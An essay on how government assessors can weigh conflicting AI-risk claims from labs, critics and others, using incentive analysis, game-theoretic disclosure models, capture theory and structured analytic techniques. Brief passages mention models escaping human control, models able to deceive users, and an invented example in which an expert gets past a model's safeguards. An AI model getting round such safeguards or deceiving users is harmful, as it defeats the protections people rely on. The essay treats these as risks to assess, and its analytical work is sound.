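# How governments can weigh opposing claims about AI risk from AI labs and their critics

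## Who makes claims about AI risk, and what they stand to gain

AI risk is the possibility that highly capable AI models cause serious harm. People might misuse them for cyberattacks or weapons, the models might malfunction, or, at the extreme, their makers might lose control of them. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. These AI labs run many of the tests on their own models and hold evidence that nobody outside has seen. Some outside critics think the labs understate the danger, and others think the labs exaggerate it.

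Governments have to form a view of AI risk while the evidence is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by independent experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. State testing only partly helps. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the same survey, notes that developers often keep key information to themselves and that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in use. The assessor (the public body or panel making the judgement) therefore depends on interested parties, the people and organisations that gain or lose by its conclusions. This difficulty predates AI. In 1976, for instance, the US government had outside critics redo its intelligence estimates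 of Soviet forces.

### Five kinds of claim

People who argue about AI risk often make several kinds of claim in one breath, and each kind needs its own evidence.

Capability claims concern what a model can do. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies, recounts the claim that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them, in some cases for under $50 a run. Outsiders can check such a claim by examining the vulnerabilities. Propensity claims concern how a model tends to behave when nobody is steering it towards harm. A model may be able to deceive its users but almost never do so. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to examine a model's propensities as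 a source of risk, in addition to its capabilities.

Safeguard claims are about the filters, monitoring and access limits that a lab puts around a model, and the lab's own rules for when to stop. Forecasts are about what later models will do and when, and they vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records predictions that AI with roughly human breadth will arrive within this decade, others that it will take ten to twenty years, and the view that the concept is too incoherent to plan around.

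Other claims are recommendations, such as pausing development, licensing it or leaving it alone. An assessor of fact can judge capabilities, propensities, safeguards and forecasts, though usually with less confidence about forecasts than about what a present model can do. Recommendations also depend on how much risk a society should accept and who should bear it, which are questions for politicians and voters. The international experts left those questions to them and proposed no specific policies.

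Many bad arguments about AI risk treat support for one kind of claim as support for another. Showing that Mythos can break into computer systems does not show that it would do so unprompted, let alone that governments should halt its successors. People also make this mistake in reverse, using the effects of a policy to judge whether a risk is real. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that US President Donald Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. A pause might well help China, which would be a reason to oppose it but no reason to doubt a test result.

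### What each party stands to gain

Labs do not always have an incentive to minimise the danger of AI, so an assessor cannot simply assume that labs understate it and critics overstate it, and then adjust each side's claims by a fixed amount.

A lab gains by calling its models safe because it sells more of them, sooner and under fewer rules. A share listing strengthens that incentive. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026, and each of its seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Legal experts told NPR that such pressure could cloud decisions about whether to delay a risky model.

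A lab may also gain by stressing danger. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists the usual suspicions about labs' warnings: that they advertise the product's power, distract from harms happening now, and justify rules that only a few well-connected companies could meet. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators made a milder claim to the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

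Alexander rejects all of these suspicions, partly by arguing that people with no stake in a lab are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that the worry is sincere and that labs did not invent it. It is weaker evidence about any particular warning a lab issues today, since a sincere person can still choose the timing and the proposed remedy to suit the company. Warnings can also hurt the lab that issues them. Anthropic told prospective investors that its stance on safety could bring "political backlash", as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

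Even one person's position can change considerably. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for federal licensing in 2023 and told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", according to the Future of Life Institute. By September 2026 he was again calling for regulation and independent testing before release.

Labs have their own reasons to dispute a competitor's warnings. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, calls talk of extreme risk a "distraction tactic" and argues that large companies use it to obtain rules that lock out smaller ones. He may be right, but because Mistral is one of the smaller companies, he would have a motive to say so even if he were wrong. The labs are not united on legislation either. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill, SB 315, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta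 opposed it.

Investors and chip makers mostly lose from a slowdown because they profit from the growth of the whole industry. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman set up Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes measures including mandatory safety testing before release. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI guardrails. An investor in Anthropic therefore has a financial stake in both campaigns, and it is not obvious which one's success would earn them more.

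Safety organisations do not sell models, but they have donors, reputations and causes. An organisation that exists to reduce catastrophic risk would struggle to raise money after announcing that the risk was small. Funding ties between organisations can also be easy to miss. The Federation of American Scientists, drawing on a meeting of about 80 participants, reported that the US government lacks the capacity to respond to more autonomous AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, co-hosted that meeting and paid for the report. The federation disclosed this, and the finding may be accurate, but an assessor who treated the two organisations as independent sources would count the same interest twice.

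Some sceptics of large AI risks have companies to protect, but others do not. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, the one "godfather" of deep learning who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as military use of AI. Her objection is about priorities, and a person can share it without thinking the larger risks are imaginary. A security expert whom Crilly interviewed for *Security expert* (2026) went further and called Anthropic's warnings about its own models hype.

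Employees see what outsiders cannot, and they have a great deal to lose by describing it. Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold an estimated $232 billion in its shares. Some employees speak anyway. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Those who leave may also gain something, such as public standing or a job at a nonprofit. Former staff who stay quiet may be content, but they may also be under contract not to criticise the company, so their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, for example, criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement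 agreement.

The government appoints the assessor, but it also has a stake in the outcome. AI has driven much of recent US economic growth, and Trump has struck deals that tie the economy more closely to the success of AI firms. David Sacks, who dismisses calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist and co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Governments also buy AI for their armed forces, and Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. Officials can also gain by stressing danger, because it gives them grounds for control. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model days after release.

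### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories allege that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, and has weakened its pledges. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

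The signatories come from more than two camps. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction, and several leaders of the PauseAI campaign. They also include Guillaume Verdon, founder of the accelerationist movement, whose members want AI built as fast as possible, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly available models, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI. Campaigners for a pause want every lab to stop. People who release models openly stand to lose if fear of dangerous models leads to restrictions, and a competitor gains when customers think less of Anthropic.

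Agreement among people with opposed interests usually counts for more than agreement within one faction, but here it counts for less than the names suggest, because the text does not commit the signatories to any shared estimate of the danger. It describes Anthropic's warnings and criticizes the company's actions. An accelerationist who thinks the warnings are nonsense could sign it, as could someone who thinks they are too mild.

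The public record supports the organisers' charge that Anthropic in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, but is mixed on their charge that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Constantin reported the first charge in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026). The Future of Life Institute describes the same change, in which a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. On the second charge, Anthropic raised concerns about one California bill, SB 1047, and helped to reshape it before giving cautious support, but it endorsed a later California bill as well as the one in Illinois. In October, a draft federal bill leaked that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026) attacked its terms in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was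 Unacceptable and Troubling*, while the company's head of federal affairs called it a translation of published proposals that left out some of what the company wanted.

Anthropic argues that someone careful has to be at the front of AI development. Amodei wrote in September that abandoning the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. At the company's listing, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. A trust that does not represent shareholders can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but the founders and shareholders can together dissolve the trust, so it supports the promise only as long as they want it to.

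"Not a safe AI company" is also a different claim from "less safe than its rivals". In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine companies, a C+. The institute's chair and its president both signed the November statement. These positions are consistent, but an assessor who asked only whether Anthropic was "safe" would get opposite-sounding answers from the same people.

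### Capture, politicisation and false balance

Capture happens when an assessment drifts towards the interests of a party being assessed, and it does not require bribery. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, evaluates models that labs submit voluntarily. It would be captured if its staff began to soften their findings so that labs would keep submitting models.

Politicisation means bending an assessment towards what the government of the day wants to hear. The same agency would be politicised if its staff softened a finding because the president had called such risks a hoax. The published text might be identical in both cases, but the remedies differ, because independence from the labs does not protect an agency from pressure by a minister.

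False balance means treating two positions as equal when the evidence for one is stronger. A parliamentary committee would make this error if it heard from one researcher who had spent months testing a model and one commentator who had never used it, and then reported that experts disagree. Fear of capture by the labs makes the error more likely, because an assessor anxious to look independent can easily print a critic's objection beside every lab claim, however weak the objection.

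### What an interested statement is worth

Assessors can weigh a statement from an interested party by estimating how much more likely the party would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Multiplying the odds that the statement is true before hearing it by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives the odds after hearing it. This is better than discarding testimony from interested parties, which would leave assessors with almost nothing to assess.

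Suppose a lab calls its model safe 95% of the time when the model is safe and, because it wants to sell, 70% of the time when the model is unsafe. An assessor starts at even odds, then hears the lab announce that the model is safe. The likelihood ratio is 95 to 70, or about 1.36, so the probability that the model is safe rises from 50% to only about 58%. The announcement is weak evidence, even if the lab does not lie very often.

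Now suppose the same lab announces that its model is unsafe. It would do that 5% of the time with a safe model and 30% of the time with an unsafe one. The announcement is therefore six times as likely if the model is unsafe, and it raises the probability of danger from 50% to about 86%. A statement against interest is valuable evidence because the speaker had a reason to keep quiet, so the most likely explanation for making the statement is that it is true. It does not settle the matter alone. If the assessor had begun with good grounds for thinking the model 90% likely to be safe, the same announcement would raise the probability of danger to only 40%.

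How much a lab's warning should count depends on whether the lab gains or loses from alarm. Suppose a second hypothetical lab profits from alarm, and calls its model dangerous 40% of the time when the model is dangerous and 25% of the time when it is safe. Its warning is 1.6 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises a 50% probability of danger to about 62%. Warnings from real labs fall somewhere between those of the two hypothetical labs, and people who disagree about Anthropic's motives are in effect disagreeing about where in that range its warnings fall.

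Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, as Alexander recounts. Risking that much money is stronger evidence that he was sincere than that he was right, because a sincere forecaster can be wrong. Anthropic's warning to investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" is weaker evidence of sincerity. US securities law requires companies to disclose material risks, and disclosure helps protect them from later lawsuits, so a company with little private fear of these risks might issue the same warning.

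The number of people making a claim can mislead in a similar way. An assessor can multiply witnesses' likelihood ratios together only when each witness adds evidence the others have not. A thousand signatories who have read the same public documents are not much better guides to what those documents show than a few careful readers. One engineer with access to unpublished test results could provide stronger evidence than all of them.

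## What theory says about evidence from parties with opposed interests

How often labs call unsafe models safe depends partly on what they expect the assessor to believe, and the assessor's beliefs should in turn depend on how often labs do this. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied such problems with simple mathematical models in which some parties know the facts and a decision maker does not. They look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which each party does the best it can given how the others behave. The results depend heavily on whether the decision maker can check the parties' claims.

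### Talk that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed speaker who wants something slightly different from the listener. In equilibrium, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the speaker reveals more when their interests are closer.

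For example, suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The lab knows the number and wants the assessor to believe it is 10 points lower. Exact reports would be useless, because if the assessor believed them, the lab would subtract 10 from every figure. Once the assessor learned to add 10 back, the lab would start subtracting 20, and so on.

A vaguer report can still be credible. The lab says "low" when the risk is below 70 and "high" when it is above, and the assessor takes these words to mean 35 and 85, the middle of each range. At a risk of exactly 70, the lab would like the assessor to believe 60. Both 35 and 85 are 25 points away from 60, so the lab is indifferent between the two words. It prefers "low" at any lower risk and "high" at any higher risk, so it has no reason to lie.

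If the lab wants to shift the assessor's belief by only 1 point, it can credibly distinguish seven ranges. If it wants to shift that belief by 25 points or more, its statements carry no information. The ranges are also uneven. In the example, "high" covers 30 points and "low" covers 70, so a warning from a lab that prefers to reassure is more precise than a reassurance.

When one side gains exactly what the other loses, cheap talk (claims with nothing to back them up) is no more informative than babbling, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The interests of labs and governments are not that opposed, because a catastrophe would ruin the lab too. A lab's unsupported statement that something has gone badly wrong is therefore fairly credible, though its unsupported statement that a risk is 2% rather than 4% is much less credible.

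Two biased speakers can sometimes reveal more than one, even if neither can prove anything. Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that when a question has several dimensions, a listener can in principle learn the whole truth from two such speakers, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) recount in *Competition in Persuasion*. The listener relies on each speaker only on matters where that speaker has no reason to mislead. A lab might be honest about which of its two models is more dangerous, for instance, while understating the danger of both. But the result requires both speakers to know the same facts and the listener to know how each is biased, and an assessor of AI can rarely count on either condition.

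Forecasts about AI are mostly cheap talk when a government needs them, because nobody can check in 2026 what models will do in 2030. An assessor can take less on trust by asking what a forecast is based on. For example, someone who predicts that models will soon carry out cyberattacks without human help may be relying on a measured rate of improvement and an assumption that the rate will continue. The forecaster can show the assessor the measurements but can only argue for the assumption. Scoring past forecasts gives forecasters a reputation to protect, but a forecast for 2040 will be scored too late to discipline anyone who makes it now.

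### Evidence that a party can withhold but not fake

Unlike talk, a test log or a working exploit is something the assessor can inspect, but the lab may choose not to show it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a reader can counter this kind of withholding by being suspicious of it.

Suppose a test scores a model's risk from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The assessor knows that the lab has run the test, and the lab wants the assessor to believe the score is as low as possible. A lab with a 1 publishes it. Silence then implies a score from 2 to 5, which averages 3.5, so a lab with a 2 also publishes. Silence now implies a score from 3 to 5, which averages 4, so a lab with a 3 publishes, and then a lab with a 4 does too. Only a lab with a 5 has nothing to gain by publishing, so the assessor can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process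 unravelling.

Unravelling stops early if the lab might have nothing to publish. Suppose there is a one-half chance that the lab has run the test, and that it publishes scores of 1, 2 and 3 but hides 4 and 5. If the assessor hears nothing, either the lab did not run the test (probability 0.5, average risk 3) or it ran the test and is hiding a bad score (probability 0.2, average risk 4.5). The assessor therefore estimates the risk as (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.5) / 0.7, or about 3.43. A lab with a 3 does better by publishing than by leaving the assessor with that estimate, and a lab with a 4 does better by hiding its score, so neither has a reason to change its behaviour.

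This is bad for the assessor and for honest labs. The assessor rates a lab that is hiding a risk of 5 at only 3.43, which understates the danger. A lab that ran no test has an average risk of 3 but is also rated 3.43, because the assessor cannot tell it from a lab that is hiding a bad result.

Knowing whether a lab has run a test is therefore useful even to an assessor who cannot see the score. If the chance that the lab has run it rises from 50% to 90%, a 5 is the only score still worth hiding, and an assessor who sees no score should estimate the risk at about 4.29. A public list of the tests each lab has run would help assessors make this inference without forcing labs to publish results.

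If a critic also sees every score the lab sees and wants the assessor to believe the highest possible number, the assessor ends up with the right number without having to reason about anyone's motives. The assessor would believe some number if it heard nothing. Whatever that number is, the lab publishes any score below it and the critic publishes any score above it. A score exactly equal to it may stay hidden, but then the assessor already believes the right number.

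*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) shows when this happens. A decision maker who understands the parties' strategies and knows which variables are relevant and what the parties want may not need them to compete. If the decision maker lacks that understanding or knowledge, competition is not generally enough. Sharply opposed interests make up for much of what the decision maker lacks, as they did in the example. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize it, the essential requirement is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party that can prove it wants it known.

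Disputes about AI often fail this requirement because the critic cannot see the scores. With no access, the critic adds nothing, and silence again implies a score of 3.43. Partial access helps in proportion. If leaks and former employees bring the critic half of the hidden 4s and 5s, the critic can reveal those. Silence then implies 3.25, which is a little less suspicious, because a bad score would have had a fair chance of leaking. A critic's failure to produce damaging evidence is reassuring only to the extent that the critic could have obtained it.

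Labs and critics may also want the assessor to make the same mistake. A lab raising money may want its model to look powerful, and so may a critic who warns of catastrophe. Suppose a capability test also runs from 1 to 5, and half the time both parties have the result, while otherwise neither does. If both prefer a high number, they publish 3, 4 and 5 and hide 1 and 2. When they publish nothing, a careful assessor would estimate the score at about 2.57. An assessor who assumed that opposed parties would reveal everything they had would estimate 3 and overrate the model. This dispute lacks a party who has seen the result and gains if the model looks weak, such as a competitor or a sceptic of AI hype.

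A lab's silence is hardest to interpret when the assessor does not know whether the lab wants a high or a low number. If both are equally likely, some silent labs are hiding 4s and 5s because they want a low number, and others are hiding 1s and 2s because they want a high one. Silence then implies an average of 3, and the assessor learns nothing from it. An assessor who cannot tell whether Anthropic gains or loses from alarm is in roughly this position.

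That seems to be a strong argument for making labs reveal their interests, but doing so could lead them to share less information. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who tells buyers about a product to steer them towards whatever earns the seller most. If buyers can see how much the seller earns on each product, the seller can no longer steer them and may stop telling them things. The model concerns sales, but an assessor that depends on voluntary submissions should worry about this much more than one that can demand evidence.

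Opposed witnesses are not always the best choice. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention a 2013 model by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee in which the decision maker is unsure whether each party is informed, and may learn most from parties who share the same extreme preference. To see how this could happen in the risk test, suppose each of two parties has an independent one-in-two chance of holding the score. If one wants a high number and the other a low one, the average squared gap between the assessor's belief and the truth is 1.0. If the assessor knows that both want a low number, the gap falls to about 0.88, because either party would have published a low score, so silence from both suggests a higher one. But if the assessor treats that silence as uninformative, the gap is 1.25. Opposed witnesses are therefore safer for an assessor who doubts its ability to interpret silence.

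### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

Someone must work to gather evidence before anyone can disclose it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models a decision maker who cannot see how hard investigators work and can pay them only according to the decision that follows. It shows that, under these conditions, two advocates with opposed interests do better than one unbiased investigator because they either gather more information or cost less.

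In a simple example, an assessor can tighten the rules on a model, loosen them or leave them alone. A search for evidence in favour of either change succeeds half the time. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the rules stay as they are. The assessor pays a neutral investigator for a change in either direction, but not for leaving the rules alone, since that would reward doing nothing. One search leads to a change half the time, and so do two, because a quarter of the time both succeed and a quarter of the time both fail. The investigator therefore gains nothing from the second search and does not make it.

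The assessor could instead pay one advocate if the rules tighten and another if they loosen. When both search, each wins the prize a quarter of the time, and an advocate who does not search never wins. A prize worth slightly more than four times the cost of a search is therefore enough to make both search.

How much this matters for AI depends on whether the assessor can see how hard investigators work. A state testing institute can give its own staff a fixed list of tests and read the logs, so it has little need for advocates in routine testing. But when an investigator spends a month on an open-ended search for a way around a model's safeguards and finds none, the assessor cannot easily tell whether the safeguards were good or the investigator gave up early. A critic who wants to embarrass the lab is more likely to keep looking.

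Two advocates may each run the same expensive test because neither trusts the other's result. Comparisons can also overstate the benefit of using advocates by comparing two of them with only one neutral investigator. In a 1998 model by Hyun Song Shin, which Gentzkow and Kamenica describe, each of the two advocates gets an independent look at the facts, while the neutral investigator gets only one look. An assessor with the money for two advocates could hire two neutral investigators instead.

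Suppression of evidence is a more serious problem. An advocate who looks for danger and finds evidence of safety has no reason to hand it over, so the assessor sees it only if the other advocate finds it independently. A neutral investigator may search less hard but has less reason to withhold what they find. An assessor who relies on advocates should therefore ask to see everything they found, not just what they chose to submit.

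The two sides may also have very different resources. *Information gatekeepers* presents a model in which two adversaries pay to gather public evidence, each hoping to sway a decision maker. When gathering becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. In a laboratory experiment based on the model, people behaved much as it predicted and made mistakes about 15% of the time.

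Labs can test their own models cheaply and have billions of dollars at stake. An outside critic may have to pay for access, cannot look inside the model and may gain only credit for being right. Labs will therefore tend to supply most of the evidence whether or not they are right, and an assessor who judged by volume would come to favour their view. Funding critics' tests would help to correct this. The theoretical model implies that labs might respond by gathering somewhat less evidence themselves, so the total could grow by less than the critics add.

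### When competition reveals less

Asking more companies to testify does not always bring out more evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company can publish a full test of its own drug or publish nothing.

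If neither company publishes its test, each sells to 25% of patients. If both publish, each sells to 34%, because some of the cautious patients now buy. If only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its competitor sells to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, they would publish both tests.

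But if each company can test the other's drug, each wants to expose its competitor, and all the information can come out. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved more generally that competition is guaranteed never to reveal less than collusion, whatever the parties want, only if each party can always add by itself any further information that the whole group could add. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), they made the stronger assumption that any party can run any test, and found that more competition tends to increase the information revealed.

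AI labs are closer to the drug companies that can test only their own products. They can try a competitor's model once it is on sale, but they cannot see its internal test results or examine the competitor's unreleased models. A lab might therefore refuse to be the only one to publish a damaging test, but prefer a rule that makes every lab publish the same test. Anthropic's change in February, from binding itself to recommending rules for the whole industry, fits this pattern, but it fits a simple wish for looser commitments equally well.

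The timing of evidence also matters. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two news organisations compete for customers who want to know whose reporters are better, and each can publish a quick report or a thorough one. Good reporters finish thorough work sooner, so a long delay exposes weak ones. Unless both organisations care enough about informing the public, at least one publishes the quick report, even though two thorough reports would inform the public better. Banning publication before a certain date reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. An assessor could similarly set a single deadline for evidence from labs and critics. A common deadline also helps because a party heard in turn may keep quiet if it expects that speaking will provoke others to reveal something worse.

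In these models, the assessor can read everything without effort, so the worst a party can do is stay silent. In practice, a party can also overwhelm a small office with technical documents, a tactic the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture".

### How an assessor comes to favour one side

The models above also assume that the assessor wants only to get the answer right. Theories of capture explain why it might stop trying, perhaps without noticing. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, established firms use regulation to keep out competitors. Later theorists broadened the idea to cover rules that are too weak.

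Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Both conditions must hold, so an assessor who agrees with a lab because the evidence is good has not been captured, and neither has one who makes a mistake without industry influence.

Dependence on labs for information is the most obvious route to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which is true of AI. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, many of whom work for the companies. If a lab leaves something out of a briefing, officials may never know to ask about it.

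Officials and lab staff may also come to think alike because they studied together, move in the same circles or admire the same people. An official who has absorbed a lab's assumptions can defend its position sincerely, so rules against gifts or secret meetings do little to prevent this. An official who hopes to work at a lab also has a reason not to offend it, and one who used to work there may still have friends there. But a ban on hiring from labs would deprive a government of many of the people who understand the models.

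Groups outside the AI industry could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of many well-organised groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, and that these groups could sway a central regulator. The same reasoning applies to people motivated by a cause rather than money. An institute that hired most of its staff from organisations alarmed about AI could drift towards their view through friendship and shared assumptions, even if nobody involved stood to profit.

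Evidence of capture in AI policy is still thin. In early 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most did not think that companies had already captured US policy, though many worried about the level of industry influence. They mainly feared regulation that was too weak or absent, the opposite of Stigler's classic case. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, ordinary advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, the management of information in 9, and the status of industry figures in 7. The interviewer had shown the experts a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, so these counts are best read as reactions to that list. They do not measure how much influence each channel had.

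*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of 27 mechanisms in five categories, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common included attempts to shape public debate and ideas, and breaches or contentious readings of existing law. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Like the interviews, this study helps an assessor know what to look for. It cannot show how often capture happens, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, and its findings depend on what journalists chose to cover.

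*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the citations in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 US federal requests and proposals concerning AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters once the researchers allowed for length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

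This result is evidence against the idea that companies win by volume of citations, at least in public. It is little evidence about what happens in private meetings. It also measures how often commenters cited sources, not how valuable those sources were, and a lab could cite nothing while describing an unpublished test that no other commenter could match. The researchers left out reports attached to comments, which might contain some of the volume. Earlier work they review found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final US rules in general, so a company may not need many citations to get its way.

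Accusations of capture can also serve an interest. The post *reverse regulatory capture*, on the forum LessWrong, uses its title as the name for the tactic of alleging capture to oppose regulation. When Mistral's chief executive makes such an accusation against larger labs, an assessor has to examine the proposed rules to find out whether it is true. The assessor can also check its own past factual findings against later evidence. Repeated errors favouring the same party would be much better evidence of capture than a single instance of agreement with that party.

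In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed limiting capture by bringing in public-interest groups as a third party. Such a group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same power to take a company to court. The regulator could still work closely with companies, which is often the cheapest way to get problems fixed, but a group with different interests would be watching. Wei and colleagues likewise recommend giving civil society more access to AI policymaking.

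The right to information matters most for assessing facts because it gives the critic the access that Milgrom and Roberts's result requires. But it covers only the regulator's own files, so the critic cannot see a test result that a lab has not shown to the government.

Companies could try to capture the third party too. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting groups compete for the role, so that others could replace one that had grown too friendly with industry. Such competition is harder to arrange with AI, because some test results would help an attacker, so a government might trust only a few people with them. A small, vetted group is also easier to win over than a large one whose members change.

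The best choice of third party depends on the claim. A safety organisation has good reason to expose a lab that hides evidence of danger, but much less reason to expose one that exaggerates what its model can do. For claims about capability, the assessor would do better to give access to a competent sceptic.

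## Experiments on structured analytic techniques

An assessor who has evidence from both labs and critics can still combine it badly. Intelligence analysts face the same problem, since they work from incomplete reports and some of their sources want to mislead them. Their agencies teach structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for exposing an analyst's assumptions and reducing bias. A government could use one of these techniques to assess AI risk, but most experiments on the best-known one have found that it does not make people's judgements more accurate.

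### How the techniques spread

A 2009 US government handbook sorts the techniques into three families. Analysts use diagnostic techniques to lay out assumptions and arguments, contrarian techniques (such as devil's advocacy) to challenge the prevailing view, and imaginative techniques (such as writing alternative scenarios) to think of outcomes they might have missed. Some techniques are very simple. In a key assumptions check, analysts list what they have taken for granted and ask what would follow if each assumption were wrong. Analysts who use indicators write down in advance which events would show that a situation is changing, then check for them regularly.

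For years, using these techniques was optional. That changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken judgement before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Official reviews partly blamed analysts' reasoning, and a 2004 US law required agencies to use alternative analysis. Britain made similar reforms. The US Defense Intelligence Agency began training all its new analysts in four techniques, and Marine Corps Intelligence worked with the research organisation RAND to develop 28 techniques for use on the battlefield.

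In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) reported that US agencies had made little effort to measure whether the techniques improved analysis. Many of the people who taught the techniques assumed that they might not help but were unlikely to do harm.

### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Analysts using ACH consider every explanation at once and try to disprove each one.

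The analyst first lists the hypotheses, ideally so that exactly one must be true, and then the evidence. Next, the analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) through 0 (neutral) to −2 (highly inconsistent). In this invented example, an assessor wants to know who could get past the safeguards on an AI model.

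| Evidence | Nobody can | Only experts can | Novices can too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab says its safeguards are strong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The lab's testers found no way past them in a week | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| An outside expert demonstrated a way past them | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fifty novices tried for a day and failed | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −1 | −4 |

The analyst removes the first row because it does not help distinguish the hypotheses, then adds up only the negative ratings. "Only experts can" has the least evidence against it, so the analyst provisionally prefers it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion would change if a few important items of evidence meant something else, reports the conclusion, and lists future observations that would support or undermine it.

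Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, point out that the British Ministry of Defence teaches a different calculation under the name ACH, in which supporting evidence counts. Analysts following its 2013 handbook ask how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, score the answer from 0 to 4 and add up the scores.

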